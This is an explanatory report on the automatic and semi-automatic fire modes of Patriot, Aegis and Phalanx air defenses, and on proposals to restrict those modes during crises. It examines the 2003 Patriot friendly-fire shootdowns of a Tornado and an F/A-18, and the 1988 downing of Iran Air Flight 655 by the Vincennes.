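# Restricting the Automatic Fire Modes of Air and Missile Defenses During Crises

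## What do automatic fire modes do, and what would restricting them mean?

Air and missile defenses detect, track and shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach a ship, base or city. Three American systems recur in debates over how much of this work a computer should do alone. Patriot is the Army's land-based system, with a radar and missile launchers on trailers. Aegis, the Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, links a large radar to several kinds of interceptor missile. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that warships carry to shoot at whatever gets past the missiles.

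Crews can set all three to an automatic mode, in which the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. The usual alternative is a semi-automatic mode, in which the system recommends a shot but fires only when a person approves. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, put the number of states that operate air defenses of some kind at 89. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 states that had or were developing defensive weapons that could select and attack targets while a person only supervised.

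Automatic fire exists because missiles can arrive faster than people can deal with them. The danger is a mistaken engagement, meaning a shot at a friendly or civil aircraft or at a target that does not exist. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because of this danger, some proposals would restrict the automatic mode in a crisis, when war threatens but has not broken out, or wherever defenses are close to civil air routes. The effect of a restriction would depend on where people are involved in the steps leading to a shot.

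### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the decision to fire at a track and the firing that follows. Patriot's is the easiest to trace because the Army has published manuals for it. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes a battery with only one manned station during the air battle, a shelter on the back of a truck. An officer and an enlisted operator sit there at two screens that show targets only as symbols, with a communications operator beside them. The radar and up to eight launchers stand outside, unmanned. According to Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides from MIT, the officer decides each track's identity and whether to shoot, while the enlisted operator helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

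The radar first searches a sector of sky, steering its beam electronically rather than rotating its antenna. When an object reflects the beam, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of that object's position, speed, height and presumed identity. The system then uses the object's behavior to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a missile that homes on radars. Classification matters a lot for Patriot because the same battery has to deal with all of these. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) assigns Patriot units every type of airborne threat from very low to high altitude, and friendly aircraft fly at the same altitudes.

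Identification is the separate task of determining whose object it is. The main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an out-of-date code is also silent, and an airliner carries no military codes. The crew can also check the track's flight history or ask a radar aircraft's crew what information they have. The result is a label on the screen, and the 1987 manual lists six: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.

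A person or the computer then has to decide whether to fire. As Bode and Watts describe it, the computer compares the track's course and speed with approved engagement zones, which draw on data about civil and friendly flight paths, while the operators consult the orders that govern their use of force. If there are several targets, the computer ranks them. After the decision to fire, the remaining steps are automatic. According to the U.S. Army handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the control computer sends a launch command to one launcher by radio or optical fiber. The radar detects the departing missile and opens a two-way data link with it, and the computer steers it toward the target until the missile's own seeker can help guide the final approach.

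Even then, a person can abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on and around Patriot for more than 35 years, breaks down the sequence and shows that the two modes differ at only one step.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Machine | Machine |
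| Classification | Machine; the crew can query it | Machine; the crew can query it |
| Identification | Machine or crew, by a separate setting | Machine or crew, by a separate setting |
| Decision to fire | A person must approve, or nothing happens | The system fires unless a person stops it |
| Launch and guidance | Machine | Machine |
| Abort in flight | A person can order it | A person can order it |

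Patriot has automatic and manual identification modes, which the 1987 manual lists separately from the two engagement modes. On paper, a battery could identify targets automatically while firing in semi-automatic mode. A person would approve every shot, but the computer would have labeled the targets. Anyone who proposes human approval as a safeguard has to specify which of the two settings they mean, and most public discussion does not.

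Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the difference at the decision step in terms of a loop. For Scharre and Horowitz, a human is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for human input, and "on the loop" when the machine can go ahead alone but a person can step in. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale, from a person deliberating about each target to a machine attacking with no human part. Unlike Scharre and Horowitz, they count a person who merely approves the machine's chosen target as "on the loop", because they argue that at the speed of an air defense engagement, approval can amount to no more than a few seconds in which to veto.

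They have a point about pressure, but the modes still differ when the crew is confused, distracted or slow, because semi-automatic mode then produces no shot and automatic mode produces one. Which outcome is better depends entirely on what is approaching. The veto in automatic mode is also limited, as Scharre and Horowitz concede, because a supervisor may be too late to prevent the first wrong engagement and able to stop only later ones.

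By Bertuccelli's rough figures, a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile needs about 50 to 100 seconds before it can launch an interceptor: 20 seconds for detection and warning, 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the likely impact point and the missile's identity, and another 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The same slides give total flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. These are classroom estimates and deserve limited trust, but they suggest that human approval of one shot at one missile can be feasible, and that it becomes difficult when several missiles arrive together or the flight is shorter.

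### Three systems and the attacks behind them

Patriot gives its crew a nearly all-or-nothing choice of automation. Hawley writes that in semi-automatic mode, it was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army missile system that came before it. Automatic mode was much more automated, and in it the operators mostly monitor the system. They can override it or engage a target by hand, but Hawley complains that it has few "decision leverage points", places where a crew could influence its logic during an engagement.

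Hawley once asked one of the prime contractor's engineers where that logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational American system against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up in the course of arms control with the Soviet Union. The evidence for this origin is Hawley's memory of one conversation, but the resemblance he describes is clear enough. Once Safeguard was authorized to begin, its computer fought the battle. That made sense for a system meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit and missing a warhead is far worse than wasting an interceptor. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many objects that are hard to identify.

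Some in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic to be the normal way of using Patriot. Studies that Hawley worked on from the late 1970s suggested otherwise for conventional air threats, because the algorithms were "brittle", handling unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it instructed units from the start not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was available from Safeguard and might be needed in a few Cold War situations.

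The Army changed its mind about the automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley judges that such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step, and that semi-automatic mode does not give enough support. He objects that the Army then came to rely on the automatic mode, which it had needed for only one kind of target.

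Aegis was built for a different threat, that Soviet ships and bombers would launch large numbers of cruise missiles at an aircraft carrier and its escorts almost simultaneously. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis missile defense program, gave this account in about 2021 in the *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a public conversation at the Washington think tank CSIS. The Navy knew that its older weapons could not cope with such a saturation attack, in which more missiles or drones arrive at once than the defense can handle in the time it has. A supersonic missile that clears the horizon 25 kilometers away and flies at 700 meters a second reaches the ship in about 36 seconds. If a crew needs 20 seconds to think about each missile, it does not have time to consider two that appear together.

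Druggan described the four Aegis settings, which the moderator of the conversation had named as manual, semi-auto, auto and auto special. In manual, people do everything. In semi-auto, the system suggests actions to the crew. In auto, it processes the engagement up to pressing the button, and in some cases presses it. Auto special is full automatic fire, which Druggan said crews use only in certain situations. "Automatic mode" as used here therefore covers auto special, and also auto whenever the crew has let the system complete the shot.

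Aegis has two further controls besides those settings. The first is what the Navy calls weapons doctrine, a set of rules that the crew loads beforehand to determine which tracks trigger which response. The crew can write these rules to exclude aircraft. The second is a switch with a firing and a non-firing position. No missile launches unless the watch team sets the switch to firing, even if a track meets the rules for firing. Aegis has similar preset rules for identification and for what appears on the displays. Together, these settings and controls give a ship's captain many more intermediate options than a Patriot officer has. Druggan was firm that the captain is responsible for every weapon that leaves the ship, automated or not.

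Phalanx is the simplest of the three. Bode and Watts trace its origins to 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles. The U.S. Navy accepted the gun into service at the end of the 1970s, and by 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes an essentially stand-alone weapon, with automatic and manual modes, that engages missiles or aircraft after they have penetrated a ship's main defenses. By then, the crew may have only seconds to respond. Because its range is short, Phalanx endangers distant airliners less than a long-range missile does, but it is no safer for friendly aircraft nearby.

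Official descriptions of human control can be ambiguous even for the Phalanx gun. Bode and Watts quote Lord Astor of Hever, who answered a parliamentary question for the British defense ministry in November 2014. He named Phalanx as an exception to the rule that humans acquire the targets, but added that a human must still authorize weapons release. The quoted statement does not specify whether that means approving each burst or deciding once to put the gun in automatic mode. A promise to keep a human in charge could therefore mean very different amounts of control.

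Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that automatic modes are meant for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. He adds that both Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. On that account, restricting automatic modes in peacetime or a crisis fits the design, because the designers expected crews to switch between automatic and human control.

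### Orders above the switch

A mode is a setting on a machine. Crews also work under orders, and a restriction can take either form.

Rules of engagement are a state's orders on when its forces may use force. They might, for instance, allow a ship to fire on an aircraft only after it has shown hostile intent. Weapons control status is a standing order that covers only how freely air defenses may fire. Under "free", they may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly; under "tight", only at what they have identified as hostile; under "hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order. The current status appears on a panel in front of the crew in Patriot's control shelter.

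Engagement authority is the right to order a shot. A named person or headquarters holds it, and that need not be whoever sits at the console. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force held the authority for any Patriot shot, although Army soldiers run the batteries. Such a crew can have a working missile, a hostile track and a system in semi-automatic mode, and still have to wait for permission by radio before firing.

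An order to hold fire restrains people, but it restrains a system in automatic mode only if someone has changed the settings to match.

### Three restrictions

The mildest-sounding proposal is to require human approval of each shot, which in practice makes semi-automatic mode the rule. An Army briefing on the 2003 accidents recommended something similar, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It urged crews to operate Patriot manually rather than on automatic, and planners to set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. In 2005, a Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriots in Iraq had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. A looser variant is raid-level approval, in which one human decision permits automatic fire against a whole identified group of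 attackers. A person still decides whether to start shooting, but doesn't have to make forty separate decisions in two minutes.

A second approach leaves automatic fire on but restricts which targets it may engage. Every system has an engagement envelope, the limits of direction, range, height, speed and target type within which it may fire. A commander could shrink it to cover only fast, very low objects heading straight for the ship, for example, which would exclude an airliner at cruising height without slowing the response to a sea-skimming missile. This is easier with Aegis, which has preloaded rules, than with Patriot. But Hawley mentions Patriot batteries running in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles in 2003, so crews could apparently limit automatic fire to one class of target. Such a limit depends on the system classifying targets correctly. If it mistakes interference for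 a ballistic missile, the false track falls inside the envelope.

The bluntest measure is to switch the automatic mode off and forbid crews to select it until somebody with the authority restores it. Patriot crews would still have semi-automatic mode, so on an ordinary day the effect is the same as requiring approval for each shot. During a raid, however, they would have to reach a headquarters before switching to automatic, whereas crews under an approval rule may have permission to switch on the spot. The measure would affect Phalanx far more, because a gun meant for the last seconds of a missile's flight is much less useful if it has to wait for someone. Leaving an Aegis ship's firing switch at non-firing goes further than turning off the automatic mode, because it would also stop launches that people had approved.

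### What a crisis changes

These restrictions would apply in crises, when airlines are often still flying, both sides have put up extra patrols, and no missiles have attacked yet. Safeguard's designers, by contrast, could plan for a sky in which almost anything that matched the criteria would be a warhead. Even in open war, friendly aircraft can far outnumber incoming missiles. The same advisory panel attributed the 2003 accidents largely to the difficulty of tracking a single incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft, according to the summary of its report in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

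A hypothetical example shows why the mix of traffic matters so much. Suppose a battery tracks 2,000 friendly and civil aircraft over some weeks, and the system wrongly labels one in a thousand of them hostile. That gives two false labels. If a war also brings 40 missiles in those weeks and the system correctly labels 95 percent of them, it produces 38 true labels, and the crew can expect a "hostile" label to be right 38 times out of 40. With the same error rates but only one missile, the label is right about one time in three. If no attack comes, every "hostile" label is wrong.

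The harm a mistaken shot could do also depends on the circumstances. In 2003, Bertuccelli estimated that a missed missile could kill perhaps thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake would kill fewer than ten. That comparison is reasonable when the aircraft is a fighter, and it favors shooting. It does not hold near an air route, where the aircraft could be an airliner. Iran Air Flight 655, which the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 on a human decision, had 290 people aboard. In a crisis, a mistaken shot might also help start a war.

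But the operators don't know whether an attack will come. If it does, it may well open with the largest salvo the enemy can fire, timed for when the defenders are least ready. Engineers built the automatic mode for those first minutes.

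## What happened when Patriot's automatic mode was restricted in 2003?

Commanders restricted Patriot's automatic mode twice during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. After a Patriot crew shot down a British jet, units left the system in automatic but put their launchers on standby. Despite this restriction, a Patriot battery killed an American pilot ten days later, and the Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission.

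Patriot's job in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though units could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed Patriot's performance, counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four coalition nations. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were covering, and the Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Crews worked under a largely automatic protocol, and the Army had trained them to trust the software.

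### A jet labeled as a missile

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which contains the British board of inquiry's findings, gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March. That was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates used in later accounts are correct. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the interceptor hit, killing both men aboard.

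The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply, the track met all the criteria for that kind of missile, and the crew fired. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within their rules of engagement and without negligence.

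Both inquiries say the crew fired, so a person apparently took this shot. The software had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base fit them. The British board thought the Army should have written much tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

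Several other safeguards had failed before the crew saw the symbol. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. A reply from it would have prevented the label. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but this battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not accounted for where the Patriots were.

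According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the board's probably deserves more weight because the board had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. A minute is long enough to call another unit. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly and engage early, which is sound advice when the missile is real, because a crew that waits may not survive.

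### Launchers on standby

Fire units then put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. This first restriction left the system in automatic mode but unable to shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement. How widely this applied is unclear. Hawley's earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), mentions only some units and attributes the wish for a second look to the crews. Still, the restriction had clear advantages, since nobody had to rewrite software or retrain a crew during a campaign, and the automatic mode stayed available for ballistic missiles.

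Two days after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery. He believed its radar had targeted his plane, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. Government Executive reported in 2003 that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that it had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to stop the system from firing. Putting launchers on standby would not prevent this kind of accident, because the pilot reacted to the radar and the battery fired no missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly article on software in military accidents, adds that pilots were afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

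The real test of the standby order came on 2 April, when two Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, while returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Patriots in the area were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the next few seconds. One battery reported an incoming missile to its command center, which also labeled the track a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops beside it. Each report made the operators at all three posts more confident that the track was a missile.

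According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command center then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a shot, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The track already met the criteria for firing, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two PAC-3s, newer interceptors that destroy their targets by hitting them directly, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

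The public versions of the official findings do not quite agree on this step. The Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the accident an ordinary mistaken decision to fire. NBC News quotes the summary, in which the center ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles launched, and the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account much better.

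There was also no missile where the system showed one. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries packed close together were picking up one another's radar signals. *Machine Failing* similarly suggests that two Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close quarters could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that is what happened over Karbala, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first. The interceptors flew to where the missile should have been, searched for it with their own seekers, and found White's jet.

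An operator could in principle have aborted the interceptors in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought that was unfair. Navy officials told White's father that the missiles reached the jet less than 10 seconds after White saw them launch. A director who had not meant to fire would have had to understand what was happening and abort the interceptors in that time. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

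The standby order failed because it relied on keeping launchers unready to prevent unintended firing, and a commander who sees a threatening track wants them ready. The table compares the order with two alternatives, semi-automatic mode and a later Army feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement.

| Arrangement | Effect of ordering launchers to ready | What fires the missile |
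|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Removes the last barrier to a shot | The system, at any track that meets the criteria |
| Semi-automatic mode, launchers on standby | Makes a shot possible | A person's approval |
| Automatic mode with Weapon Safe on | None, because the launchers need not be on standby | A person's consent |

An order to prepare has the same effect as an order to shoot only under the first arrangement. A restriction that leaves the automatic mode armed depends on everyone in the chain of command remembering that it is armed, including people at headquarters who cannot see the battery's switches.

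Still, the standby order did not cause White's death. Without it, the batteries would have fired at the same false track automatically, and probably sooner. Semi-automatic mode might not have saved him either, since operators at three posts believed the track was a missile and could well have approved the shot. But it would have required someone to decide whether to fire, and the tactical director had not yet made that decision.

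### Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties

American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistaken. The system seems very reliable if the errors are instead compared with the number of coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties.

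The figures answer different questions. A pilot wants to know how likely a flight is to draw a shot, and the answer is about 0.005 percent. A commander deciding how far to trust the system wants to know how likely a shot is to be wrong, which depends, as in the earlier example of the 2,000 aircraft, on how many real missiles come:

share of wrong shots = (friendly sorties × error rate) ÷ (friendly sorties × error rate + missiles engaged)

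Patriots shot at friendly aircraft on 2 of 41,000 sorties, an error rate of 1 in 20,500, and engaged nine missiles, so friendly aircraft accounted for 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the share would have been 2 of 92, about 2 percent, with no improvement in the software. To reach 1 percent with only nine missiles, the error rate would have had to be 22 times lower, or roughly 1 in 450,000 friendly sorties.

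The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, and concluded that an automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks fit these conditions poorly. The Patriot force was also large for so small a threat. The Board estimated that its 60 or so fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare fault would be likely to kill someone.

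Two accidents are too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. If the 11 engagements were independent trials with the same chance of error, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 percent to 52 percent. Sources also differ slightly on the count. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 incident, although no Patriot fired at that aircraft. According to NBC News, Central Command officials said at least ten missiles were shot down over Kuwait, and with ten the share would be 2 in 12.

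### The Air Force takes away the authority to fire

The second restriction was much stricter. After White's death, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission from its controlling authority. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army's land commander had operational command of the Patriot batteries, but an air operations center in Saudi Arabia under an Air Force general had tactical control of all air defense.

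The restriction addressed the weakness of the standby order, because an order to get ready no longer implied permission to fire. It would also have covered the Tornado, which a Patriot crew had engaged under its right of self-defense. On paper, batteries could no longer fire at any class of target on their own judgment, but the restriction still relied on crews setting their consoles to match the order.

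Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get such permission. In his view, the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". There were no further Patriot launches or mistaken engagements in the war, but there were also, "luckily", no more ballistic missiles to shoot.

The war therefore doesn't show how much the restriction weakened the defense against missiles. All nine missiles that Patriots engaged had come in roughly the first two weeks. If Iraq had kept up that pace, batteries that had to ask before firing would have faced about nine more in the next two weeks. Some requests would probably have been approved in time. Bertuccelli's classroom estimates give one type of Iraqi missile a flight time of three to four minutes, and a headquarters expecting an attack might answer within that time. Other requests might have failed, particularly if missiles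 had arrived together or the radio relay had broken down. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads, and a single missile that got through because of a late answer could have killed more people than both accidents.

The Air Force may still have chosen correctly. By early April, coalition troops were near Baghdad, hundreds of friendly aircraft were flying each day, and the missile threat could reasonably have looked smaller than at the start of the war. Imposing the same restriction at the beginning of a war would be much riskier.

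### What the inquiries proposed

The Army's lessons briefing, which appeared within months, recommended manual operation and also said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", as quoted by Government Executive. "Autonomous" here most likely means cut off from headquarters, as the battery that shot down the Tornado was. A battery can be autonomous in this sense even in semi-automatic mode. The briefing's two recommendations therefore addressed separate problems, automatic firing and the isolation of crews.

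It gave reasons to think that neither would be enough without better identification. In earlier exercises in the region, crews had positively identified too few aircraft. Transponders sometimes jammed because so many systems were querying them at once. Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

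The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have a larger role and asked for new software, displays and training to support it. The classified version of its report used stronger language. An unclassified extract that Hawley reproduces recommends moving toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. The Board did not want to remove the automatic mode. It expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with aircraft and missiles to fight at the same time. It was openly puzzled that no one had fixed encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in repeated exercises. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

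Hawley's own proposals focused on the crews. In 2004 he joined an Army Research Laboratory team that examined the accidents at the request of Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defense school. The team agreed that soldiers rather than software should make the final decision. But Hawley doubts that having this authority helps much if a crew cannot use it, and research on vigilance and trust in automation supports him. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

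Hawley uses "prudent use" to mean that crews should assume the system can be wrong and learn through experience when to trust it. They need long practice on difficult cases, and developers need to involve them before the design is fixed. He accepts near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who insist on checking everything.

*Machine Failing* is more skeptical about crews, arguing that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. It traces the problem to how the Army buys software. Developers settled the design early and didn't test it with soldiers until late, when changes were expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. The argument about time is convincing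 for the F/A-18, where a better crew would still have seen two batteries agree. It is weaker for the Tornado, if the British board was right that the crew had a minute. A crew that knew about the fault, and knew which missiles Iraq had, could have used that minute to check.

### What the Army changed

The most direct response to the accidents was the Weapon Safe feature. Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal that it had the same practical effect as standby without standby's drawback, and calls it a step back from fully automated operation.

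The Army also tried to move the decision to fire out of the battery's shelter. Hawley describes a new fire coordination center at the battalion command post, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, its larger team would replace the two people in the shelter as the "trigger-puller". The Army still had to show that this team could see enough to make better decisions and could make them quickly enough.

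The first big test of the revised software and procedures, in about 2006, was discouraging. Simulated friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", and so were the dropped tracks and lost network connections that lead to them. The test unit had completed its scheduled training without reaching the required level of performance. The Army's evaluators concluded that operating the upgraded system required more than the training standards at the time provided.

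Training changed somewhat. Crews began to practice situations like those of 2003 and to question the system's labels. The Army Research Laboratory team also successfully demonstrated a more demanding course with an operational unit. Afterward, units could get the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important. Routine Army reassignments kept moving people out of Patriot crews before they became experts. In 2017 Hawley reported that the same kinds of accidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

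The Air Force's hold on engagement authority, which began as an emergency restriction in April 2003, was also still in place.

### Patriot in 2025 and 2026

Patriot still has both automatic and semi-automatic modes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and in semi-automatic a person still decides based on labels the computer supplies. In an undated article from AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, a Patriot crew says higher headquarters also tells them what is a threat, partly to prevent shots at friendly aircraft and false tracks. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a similar connection to higher headquarters.

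The missile threat has grown greatly. The Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East shot down more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in 14 months of fighting with Iran, according to Aviation Week. In June 2025, a small crew at Al Udeid air base in Qatar took part in what *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (Altman, 2025) describes as the biggest Patriot salvo the United States had ever fired. Battles like these are much closer to the heavy attacks for which the Defense Science Board thought an automatic protocol was necessary. Little public information exists about which mode the crews used, so their success doesn't show how many shots people approved individually.

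Aviation Week reports that the Army is also moving away from lone Patriot batteries that operate "in a vacuum". The lessons briefing recommended a similar change in 2003, but the Army is now making it largely because an enemy is targeting the batteries themselves.

Mistaken engagements have continued in the region, but the most prominent recent one is poor evidence about Patriot. On 1 March 2026, U.S. time, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. A Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, which relays a report in The Wall Street Journal. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) had attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, which prompted speculation about a ground-based missile system. If the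 report of a fighter is right, the accident involved a pilot rather than Patriot's automatic mode.

A Patriot interceptor probably did cause damage in Bahrain eight days later. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) studied video of a launch and images of wrecked homes on Sitra island. They concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated interceptor had passed over the neighborhood and that its low-altitude explosion had done most of the damage. They found no sign of debris from an Iranian drone. A person who approves a shot can check the target's identity, but the interceptor may still explode over homes.

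## Would requiring human approval prevent mistaken shootdowns?

In two of the best-documented mistaken engagements by American forces, a ship's captain decided to fire. The Aegis cruisers *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024, respectively. Because a person had already made the decision in both cases, a rule requiring human approval would probably not have prevented either one. Approval can stop a mistake if the person giving it has better information than the person or system that identified the target, but a crew under attack often doesn't.

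### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's data tapes let his team compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew said and did.

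| Minutes after takeoff | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | Just off the ground | Labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | Announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
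| 6 | 14 | 12,000 | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | Fired two missiles |

The aircraft never descended, and its transponder sent a civil code from takeoff until the missiles hit. Two mistakes in the ship's combat information center, the room from which a crew directs the fighting, led the crew to believe it was a diving fighter.

The first mistake involved a separate IFF unit, which queries aircraft at a chosen distance and does not follow a moving track. An operator left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The crew associated the reply's code with Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced an F-14. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner's track.

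The second mistake came 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision. A sailor relaying information about the track began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested that the cause may have been "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The captain's air defense adviser passed the reports on as fact. General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's console would have shown the altitude increasing. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude.

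Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, offers a different explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reused the old number for a U.S. Navy jet that was descending far away. In Cox's account, the captain asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, and received a correct answer about the jet. Fogarty concluded that the data link had not confused two tracks. But his timeline gives Cox some support, because it shows an operator briefly calling up number 4474 and finding an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about that speed, when it was flying at about 380 knots.

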